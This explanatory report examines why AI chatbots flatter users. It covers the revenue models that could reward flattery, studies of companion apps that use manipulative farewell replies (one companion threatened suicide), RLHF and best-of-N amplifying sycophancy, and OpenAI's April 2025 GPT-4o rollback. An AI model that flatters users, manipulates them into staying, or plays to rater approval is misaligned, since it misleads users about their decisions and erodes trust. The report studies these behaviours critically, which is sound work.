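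| Case | Conversations a month | Monthly retention | Value of a subscriber | Value of an ad-supported user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra praise | 60 | 90% | $140 | $30 |
| Praise makes users stay longer and talk a little more | 66 | 92% | $167.50 | $41.25 |
| Praise only makes users talk more | 90 | 90% | $110 | $45 |

Both kinds of user become more valuable in the second case, mainly because the average customer stays for twelve and a half months instead of ten. Better retention alone would have raised a subscriber's value to $175, but his extra conversations cost the company $7.50. An ad-supported user's extra conversations add $3.75 to his value.

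In the third case, the company loses $30 by encouraging the subscriber to talk more, because he pays the same $20 however much he talks. Retention would have to rise to about 92.1% to make up the loss. The ad-supported user, by contrast, becomes worth 50% more, even though he leaves no later than before.

The formula leaves out the cost of attracting customers and treats a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today. It also assumes a customer is as likely to leave in the twentieth month as in the first, which is probably wrong. These simplifications affect the dollar amounts more than the contrast between the two plans.

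If praise let the company charge 40 cents more a month, about the upper limit that the PRISM-X bids suggested, the company would gain $4 per subscriber in this example. It would gain about as much by raising retention from 90% to 90.3%.

An experiment would need nearly 160,000 customers in each group to detect that change reliably over one month. Academic researchers rarely have so many participants, but ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). A company could therefore find that flattery is profitable even when the effect is too small for outside researchers to detect.

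### How strong the advertising incentive is

A company can charge for a plan and also show advertising on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced advertising for the free version and for ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month, but not for the more expensive plans. For a plan like Go, the margin is *p* + (*a* − *c*)*q*. With the example's costs and advertising income, a Go subscriber who has 60 conversations a month is worth $110, and one who has 90 is worth $125. A company can therefore also profit from extra conversations with a paying customer.

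That result depends on advertisers paying more for a conversation than it costs to run. The example assumes advertising income of $9 a month per user, and OpenAI's seems to be far lower. Its advertising income is running at $3 billion a year, or about 23 cents a month for each of its roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. The figure for people who see ads must be higher, because OpenAI doesn't show them everywhere or to everyone. But if a free user's conversations cost more than they bring in, encouraging the user to talk more would lose money, as it does with a subscriber.

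Advertising was a small part of OpenAI's business at the end of August. *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, put it at 2.5% of annualized revenue of about $40 billion. Advertising has grown quickly since then, but OpenAI probably still has more to gain from keeping subscribers and business customers than from making free users talk longer.

Extra conversations may also be worth less to advertisers than ordinary ones. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. A user who stays another twenty minutes to hear praise for his instincts as a founder isn't trying to buy anything. If praise mostly adds conversations like his, average income per conversation will fall as the number of conversations rises.

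When OpenAI announced the ads, it also said they could not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. Chatbots tend to be more sycophantic about personal matters, so some of the most flattering conversations may earn nothing from ads. The flattery could still earn money indirectly if someone who felt understood came back later to ask about something ads can appear beside, such as which laptop to buy.

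OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimize for time spent in the product. Neither promise rules out flattery. Advertisers have no obvious interest in whether ChatGPT praises a user's business plan, so keeping their influence out of its answers would not prevent that praise. A company that does not optimize for time spent could still train its product for high ratings or frequent return visits, both of which praise might increase.

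OpenAI says it puts users' trust before revenue. Communicate Online, a trade publication, notes that others doubt how long its principles will last, including Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher who warned in The New York Times of strong commercial incentives. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* compares OpenAI with Facebook, which kept running fraudulent and harmful ads after learning of the damage, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation. These predictions are based on what another company did and are not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promises.

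### Purchases inside the conversation

With in-app purchases, a company earns money when the user decides to buy something, so its revenue depends on how he feels at that moment. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five of the most popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, they used each app as a new customer would, first without paying and then with a subscription.

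All five apps had their own virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to track how much real money they spend. Three gave users some for opening the app each day. Linky put the daily reward on the page that sells subscriptions, so anyone who collected it was likely to see the offer again. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time a user opened a chat.

Some apps also gave the companion a role in sales. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription page, and the companion expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. The researchers disagreed about whether a character's thank-you message after a purchase was a dark pattern, meaning a design that benefits a company at the user's expense. Unlike a shop assistant's thanks, a companion's warmth is much of the product, so an app that shows more of it after each purchase may teach the user that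 spending money earns affection.

But seeing a price beside the companion's face could also remind the user that the companion is selling something, and he might come to distrust its compliments, as shoppers distrusted the sunglasses clerk's.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She said she then trusted it more and asked for its judgment more often. Another woman turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree with her.

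A third user paid $40 and thought it was worth it because his companion could relate to his family problems. The companion had told him that it was autistic too and that its own family had resented it. He was paying to feel understood, and this invented shared history helped him feel that way. Praise is only one way to make a user feel understood, and these interviews can't separate its effect from the others.

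The woman whose companion had praised her for retreating also argued with it. During arguments it would block her, and she had to win it back. The app limited free messages each day, and she told the researchers that "when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast", after which she had to pay for more. An app that charges for extra messages can profit from arguments as easily as from praise, provided the user stays to make up.

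Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online forums, and some participants had already written publicly about their companions, so their experiences may be unusually intense. The participants couldn't know whether the company had designed the arguments to sell messages. But their accounts show how a company could profit from extra conversation without running ads.

#### Shopping commissions

A company that earns shopping commissions can make a lot from one conversation. Suppose a chatbot accepts the dog groomer's booking forecast and helps him choose a $30,000 van. At a 1% commission, the company makes $300, more than twice the value of the subscriber in the earlier example. It keeps that money even if he cancels his subscription when the bookings don't come.

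Usman and colleagues' results suggest that flattery may help to win such a sale, but a chatbot could also win it without praise, simply by not criticizing the forecast. The commission gives the company a reason to avoid saying anything that would stop the purchase, and honest criticism of a business plan easily could.

This incentive is mostly potential at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI announced a payment service that lets AI agents complete purchases for users, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI takes no share of these purchases for now, but they could become a source of revenue, according to Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026). Inquisitr reports that OpenAI had earlier launched a feature called Instant Checkout and quickly changed course.

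The wallet requires the user to approve each purchase and pass a security check. He therefore has a moment to reconsider, unlike the students who had five seconds to judge a department store. But that pause won't help him much if the only assessment of his forecast came from the chatbot that recommended the van.

### When the buyer is someone else

When a business buys a chatbot, the people who use it and hear its praise are often not the ones paying for it. An employer that buys a chatbot for 500 programmers wants working code. If the chatbot calls their code elegant when it contains a security flaw, the programmers enjoy the compliment, but the employer pays to fix the flaw.

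When an employer pays a fixed price per employee, the margin is *p* − *cq*, as with a consumer subscription, but the employer decides whether to renew. Gordon's meta-analysis suggests that this weakens the incentive to flatter, because ingratiation had a larger effect on how much people liked someone than on how they rated that person's work. An employer can also measure errors and completed tasks, which a user asking about his marriage can't easily do.

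Flattery could still help sell a chatbot to an employer that asks its staff which product they prefer. The manager who signs the contract may also have tried the chatbot on his own strategy memo and enjoyed the praise.

When a developer pays a fee *f* per conversation, the model's supplier earns a margin of (*f* − *c*)*q*, which has the same form as the margin from advertising. Suppose a small company builds a companion app on these terms and instructs the model to be adoring. If users talk twice as much, the supplier's income doubles, although the supplier never chose the flattering personality. The app company's bill doubles too, so if it charges users a flat subscription, it has to hope they also stay subscribed longer.

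The table compares the direct effect of extra conversations under each arrangement, before any change in retention.

| How the company earns money | Monthly margin | Effect of more conversations | Main way praise could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | *p* − *cq* | Lower margin | Fewer users cancel |
| Advertising | (*a* − *c*)*q* | Higher margin if ads earn more than conversations cost | Users return more often and talk more |
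| In-app purchases | Purchases − *cq* | Lower margin unless users buy more | Users spend money on a companion they like |
| Shopping commission | Commissions − *cq* | Lower margin unless users buy more | Users accept more recommendations |
| Contract with a fixed price per employee | *p* − *cq* | Lower margin | Employees ask to keep the product |
| Contract charged by usage | (*f* − *c*)*q* | Higher margin if the fee exceeds the cost | Another company's customers talk more |

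A company doesn't always act on these margins. It can count messages today but may have to wait a year to learn what a customer was worth, so its staff may aim for more messages and hope that profit follows. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and badly chosen targets as separate possible causes of harmful behavior in AI companions, and note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimized it for engagement. A subscription company that rewards its product for long conversations could make it both more flattering and less profitable.

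### What flattery can cost

Some users will notice the flattery and leave. In the illustrative example, suppose praise works on most customers but puts others off. Those it puts off talk no more than before, and only 80% of them stay from one month to the next. A subscriber who reacts badly is worth $70, compared with $167.50 for one who responds well. The company would lose money on flattery if more than about 28% of subscribers reacted badly. With advertising, the limit would be about 43%, because users who enjoy the praise bring in extra income by talking more.

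Publicity and lawsuits add costs that do not depend on how much a customer enjoys the product. If *L* is the expected cost of these per customer, then:

*V* = *m* / (1 − *r*) − *L*

Suppose flattery leads one customer in 10,000 to a serious harm, such as acting on a delusion that the chatbot had praised, and each case costs the company $100,000 in legal fees and compensation. Then *L* is $10. In the example, praise added $27.50 to the value of a subscriber, so the company would still be $17.50 ahead. Praise added only $11.25 to the value of an ad-supported user, so the company would be $1.25 ahead.

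A company funded by advertising earns little from each user, which may make it more tolerant of annoyed customers but more vulnerable to lawsuits. The probability and cost of a claim are unknown, and a single case can cost much more than its direct expenses if news reports put off potential customers.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

The best evidence of such a trade-off in companion apps concerns emotional appeals rather than praise. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, summarizes research on what the apps do when a user says he is leaving.

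#### What the apps did

He and his colleagues first audited six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to a user's goodbye used some form of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, hinted at something they would miss, described holding them back by the arm, or carried on as if they had not said goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and wellness, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative.

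Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, but one app isn't enough to show that its focus was the reason. In three of the other apps, including PolyBuzz, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Some of those characters may have been clingy because their creators wrote them that way, not because the company wanted every companion to be clingy.

#### What people did next

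In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a farewell. The chatbot replied at random with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

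| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterward | Extra time in seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

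The largest reported effect was a 14-fold increase in continued use. The multiple is so high because people who received a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", made people curious enough to stay, but it gained the company only between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half of use.

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the messages that people sent after the other appeals. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough."

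In a third experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, so it did not require much of a relationship.

#### What it might cost the company

People found all five manipulative replies more manipulative than the neutral one. Restraint, claims of need and pressure to answer also made people significantly more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, but the hint and the complaint about leaving too soon did not. Because the hint also kept people longest, it was the most attractive tactic for the company.

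Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, reports De Freitas's view that people are not very good at detecting such manipulation. De Freitas's own results suggest a slightly different explanation. People did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but apparently not by enough to put them off. He also found that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity, as the Persuasion Knowledge Model would predict.

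The figures for intended cancellations need some caution because participants were reading about an imaginary app and had no companion to lose or subscription to cancel. The neutral reply in this experiment was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made some people want to leave and hidden a small increase in intended cancellations from the milder tactics. Nobody measured whether users returned the next day or canceled the next month.

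One user Chen and Hiniker interviewed had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. Another tried to leave a possessive character on Character.ai, and it threatened suicide. She said she was now afraid to try a relationship with an AI again, so the threat may have lost the whole industry a customer.

#### How this differs from praise

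A compliment gives the user something he likes, and the company hopes he will come back for more. A farewell hook, which hints that he will miss something if he leaves, gives him a reason to stay now, even if he doesn't enjoy it. In the model, praise could raise both *r* and *q*, while the hook raises *q* a little and may leave *r* unchanged or lower it.

The complaint about leaving too soon ("We were just starting to get to know each other!") is the closest to flattery, because it implies that the user is good company. It gained less than one extra message on average, but it didn't significantly increase people's intention to stop using the app. A companion might therefore be able to mix a little flattery into its appeals without much risk, although this experiment didn't test compliments directly.

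Farewell hooks make little sense for a company that earns only flat subscriptions, because it would be paying for messages that nobody enjoyed. They make more sense for companion apps that show ads or charge for extra messages, and they could also help a subscription app when a user is about to cancel. When Rauh and colleagues told companions they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's companion begged the user not to go and said it would miss the friendship. These were single replies, so they don't show how often the apps do this.

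Companion apps can also have long sessions and still lose many users over time, which changes the value of a small gain in retention. In the example, raising retention from 90% to 92% makes a subscriber worth 25% more if he talks no more than before. If an app keeps only half its users each month, the same rise of two percentage points makes a subscriber worth 4% more. Such an app has less to gain from slowly building goodwill and more reason to sell something before the user leaves.

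## How user approval trains models to flatter

A chatbot can learn to flatter users even if no one at the company intended it. Developers train chatbots partly on how people judge the chatbots' answers. If people even slightly prefer answers that flatter them, training can make those answers much more common.

### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. Developers first train it on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a request, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave), and whether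 users like it.

The part that depends on people's approval usually works as a loop:

1. People see two answers to the same request and choose one, which produces preference data.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices.
3. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.
4. The company tries the new version on a small group of users in an A/B test and decides whether to release it.

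Users then rate the released version, and the loop starts again. AI researchers call the training part reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the chance that a person prefers A is:

*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

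Suppose reply A tells the dog groomer that he has the instincts of a born founder and ignores a flaw in his booking forecast, while reply B questions the forecast. Missing the flaw lowers A's score by 0.3, but the compliment raises it by 0.5, so A scores 0.2 higher than B overall. Since σ(0.2) is about 0.55, users prefer A in about 55% of comparisons.

A system that always picks the reply with the higher predicted reward will pick A every time, even if raters only slightly preferred it. Every user with a similar plan will then get reply A. The reward model may also record only that A scored higher, not that it was the worse advice.

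Evidence of this preference goes back to 2023, when Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched a user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). The preference remained after they accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. Training can turn even a small preference into a large change in behavior.

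### How training amplifies a preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but most of their mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, including flattery.

In their description of training, developers maximize the reward but penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior. If training worked perfectly, it would change the original probability *π*₀(*y*) of each answer *y* to:

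*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*))

The number β measures how hard training pushes toward a high reward. If a share *p* of the model's answers flattered the user before training, that share changes by:

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) among flattering answers, *m*₀ is the average among the others, and *Z* is the average among all answers.

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its replies to business plans, and flattering replies score 0.2 higher than honest ones. Training raises that share to 45% with β at 10 and to 86% with β at 20. If the chatbot had started out flattering the user in only one reply in a thousand, training with β at 10 would have raised the share to just 0.7%.

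A model rarely endorses a user's mistake about a fact it has learned well, so training has few such endorsements to amplify. Amplification is probably stronger when users ask about a quarrel or a business plan, because those questions seldom have an answer the model has learned as well.

A company can also use the reward model without further training. The system drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest predicted reward, a method called best-of-*N*. In the same example, the chance of the user getting a flattering reply rises from 10% with one draft to 34% with four and 81% with sixteen.

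#### When raters punish the worst flattery

Shapira and colleagues show that flattery can score lower than honesty on average even if raters favor most flattering replies over honest ones, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten flattering replies are mild and win 55% of comparisons with an honest reply, while the tenth is effusive and wins only 5%. The mild replies score 0.2 above the honest one and the effusive reply scores 2.9 below it, so flattering replies score about 0.1 lower on average.

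Very gentle training would make flattery slightly less common in this example. Stronger training would eliminate the gushing replies and favor the mildly flattering ones, which score highest. Human feedback could therefore replace obvious flattery with flattery that users don't notice.

#### Testing real reward models

Shapira and colleagues also tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave endorsements the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

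The researchers then used best-of-*N* with an increasing number of drafts. More drafts made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less likely on the others.

The reward models thus favored correction on most questions, so human feedback doesn't always push a model toward sycophancy. But the model was more sycophantic across the whole set of questions after reinforcement learning than before it. The PRISM-X models also became slightly more sycophantic after further training on people's ratings. Raters are more likely to favor correction on factual questions, where they can often check the answer, than on questions they can't check, such as whether someone has the instincts of a founder.

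#### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the business-plan example, a similar penalty on flattery would need to be 0.2 to cancel flattery's advantage and keep its share at 10%.

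They did not test this remedy, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Recognizing which replies to penalize is the hard part. ELEPHANT's validation detector could not distinguish sound, warm advice from unearned endorsement, and a model in training may learn forms of flattery that a detector misses. The company would also have to accept lower ratings from its users.

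Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own requests, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it. A paid rater has less reason to want someone else's forecast to be right. Nobody has tested this conjecture directly, but in 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings of their own conversations a larger role in training.

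### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined changes to how GPT-4o used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI said in its early assessment that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

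A small change in how training signals are weighted can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on users' ratings. The honest reply has the higher combined score as long as ratings make up less than 37.5% of the total weight. Above that level, a system that always picks the higher-scoring reply switches completely to flattery. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

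#### Tests and release

OpenAI's tests did not catch GPT-4o's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored sets of tasks, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests specifically measured it.

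Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had done well on its measurements. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

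By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night the company reduced much of the harm without retraining the model by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

#### Why the A/B test looked good

OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys a compliment the first time may be irritated by the tenth. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking AI became less engaging to people over four weeks.

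Another possible explanation is that users in an A/B test mostly see only their own conversations, whereas after the release people shared absurd examples with each other. Someone who had enjoyed being called a genius could now see ChatGPT praising a soggy cereal cafe. This is the change of meaning that Friestad and Wright describe, when a person comes to see a remark as a tactic. Or most users may have kept liking the update, and the complaints may have come from a vocal minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say only that the "most vocal users" hated it.

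#### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models:

- It would treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to the impressions of expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release.
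- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. The commitment to block releases even when A/B tests look good addresses the April decision most directly. But each time the company keeps that commitment, it gives up a version its users appear to like.

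### The tests of return visits

OpenAI's detailed account lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measure, but doesn't say what the April test found about them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers had made many candidate versions and chosen a few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

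Academic studies have not directly measured whether flattery brings people back to a chatbot, so the reporting on HH is the best available evidence that it can. This evidence is hard to interpret because the reporters give no figures and HH differed from earlier versions in more than flattery. Users might have returned because it remembered them better or gave more up-to-date answers. A cleaner test would compare HH with a version that had the same abilities but gave fewer compliments.

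The report also suggests that the warnings were more specific than OpenAI's account implies. OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had seemed off to the team. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then the company's formal record omitted a problem that some staff knew about.

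The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG internally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the versions Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Updates combine many changes, so a company may keep some flattery to avoid losing other improvements.

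The same methods may have contributed to GPT-4o's popularity before April. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal story published in To Vima, reports that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model. People involved in the training said that staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Those jumps could have many causes, including better answers and publicity. But if staff believed that training on users' choices had caused them, they had a reason to keep doing it.

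### Strategy or by-product?

Critics and OpenAI disagree about whether the flattery was intended. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that chatbots are sycophantic because of "corporate for-profit decisions" and that nothing in the technology requires it. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI go further and allege a deliberate plan. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximize engagement. Eight states that sued in October 2026 say the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to build trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

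OpenAI presents the April flattery as a mistake. This is plausible because training on user ratings can produce flattery even when the company collected those ratings to identify bad answers. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company's Model Spec, as quoted by Fortune, also says that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". A company that wanted flattery would be unlikely to publish that rule, although it could do so and still reward its staff for something else.

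Schneier's argument treats two decisions as one. OpenAI chose to train on users' approval and to use A/B tests in deciding what to release, but it could have done so without knowing that this would produce flattery. If it learned that users were approving of flattery and kept it anyway, then it chose flattery too.

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, even though its tests had shown more return visits. The rollback is some evidence that the company didn't want engagement above all, but it doesn't settle the matter, because public ridicule can drive users away and a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. OpenAI's decision in August 2025 to replace GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, is better evidence against a lasting strategy of flattery.

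In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The memo shows that the company wanted more use, but not that it meant to increase use through praise.

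Based on the public evidence, OpenAI probably did not set out to make ChatGPT flatter people, but when some of its staff noticed the flattery, the company gave more weight to measurements that flattery could improve. The commercial incentive would then have mainly influenced which warnings the company acted on and which versions it released.

Internal records could show whether this is right. The most useful would answer four questions:

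- **What did training reward?** If return visits or long conversations were themselves a reward signal, the company was training for engagement directly. If they affected only the choice of which version to release, the link is weaker.
- **What did staff think caused the return visits?** A test that removed HH's compliments and found fewer daily returns would show that they knew flattery was bringing people back. Without such a test, they may have credited better memory or better answers.
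- **What happened when measurements conflicted?** Once OpenAI had tests for sycophancy, some versions may have done worse on them but better on return visits. Repeatedly releasing those versions would look like a strategy, and repeatedly rejecting them would support OpenAI's account.
- **What did managers reward?** Bonuses or promotions tied to daily use would give staff a reason to tolerate flattery, even if nobody mentioned it.

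Investigators may already have asked for some of these records. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Documents that cover both topics would show whether anyone at the company had connected the praise with the return visits before it released HH.

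## Competition, reputation and the supply of flattery

OpenAI's rivals also influenced its choices about ChatGPT. In his October 2025 message to employees, Nick Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder, a technology news site, links the urgency to the revenue growth that OpenAI needed to justify a valuation of about $500 billion. Competition gives a company a strong reason to please its users, which it could do with either praise or better answers.

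### How competition could increase flattery

Suppose two companies have five million subscribers each and equally candid chatbots. One company makes its chatbot more flattering and wins 500,000 subscribers from the other. The second company then does the same and wins them back. Each company still has five million subscribers, but all ten million now get worse advice. If only one company made its chatbot candid again, it would lose subscribers to the other.

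This can happen if people choose a chatbot by how the conversation feels. A user can tell within minutes whether a chatbot is pleasant, but the dog groomer may need a year to learn that his booking forecast was wrong, and he may then blame the economy. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), Ahmed of the University of Toronto calls this a "slow and invisible dark side of AI", because people who constantly receive validation stop questioning their decisions.

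Better-informed users would not solve the whole problem, because some of the harm falls on other people. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a quarrel after a chatbot told them they were right. A user's brother may never get an apology as a result, but he has no say in which chatbot the user pays for. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and competition for the user's money does not reduce it.

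### What could restrain it

The same rivalry would reduce flattery if enough customers disliked it. A company could advertise a chatbot that finds flaws in business plans and attract people like the entrepreneur on Reddit who left ChatGPT for Grok. Employers who pay for correct work also give AI companies a reason to train accurate models. If a company sells the same model to employers and consumers, consumers should get some of that accuracy too.

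Flattery can also damage a brand when people share ridiculous examples, as they did before OpenAI's rollback in April 2025. In BusinessGhana's *How AI chatbots keep you chatting*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler acknowledges that companies have an indirect incentive to supply sycophancy if users like it, but adds that things users like in small doses often lead to behavior "that they actually don't like".

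Customers can't easily check whether a chatbot marketed as candid really is, so one that only sounds blunt could win the same customers.

### An experiment with thirty decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, provides the broadest evidence on whether the market is making things worse. In March 2026, they asked 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or choosing how much money to share with a stranger.

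Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. Conversations lasted about three minutes, after which participants made their final choice.

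The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point if it supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all thirty tasks. If users followed its lead, those who started with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann call this polarization, and 82.3% of the 249 researchers they surveyed expected it.

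The opposite happened. The table gives the distance between the two groups' final choices, in standard deviations.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Distance between the two groups' final choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot brought the groups about a fifth closer together and made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot left the groups about as far apart as they were without any chatbot, so sycophancy influenced people, but not enough to push them further apart.

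Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it still raised points that users had overlooked. One participant was leaning toward taking many counting jobs that paid 25 cents each. The chatbot agreed that more jobs would earn more money, but warned that the work could feel longer than expected. The participant considered 20 jobs and settled on 10. Someone who already favors an option has usually thought of the reasons for it, so one reason against it may affect the decision more than several reasons in favor.

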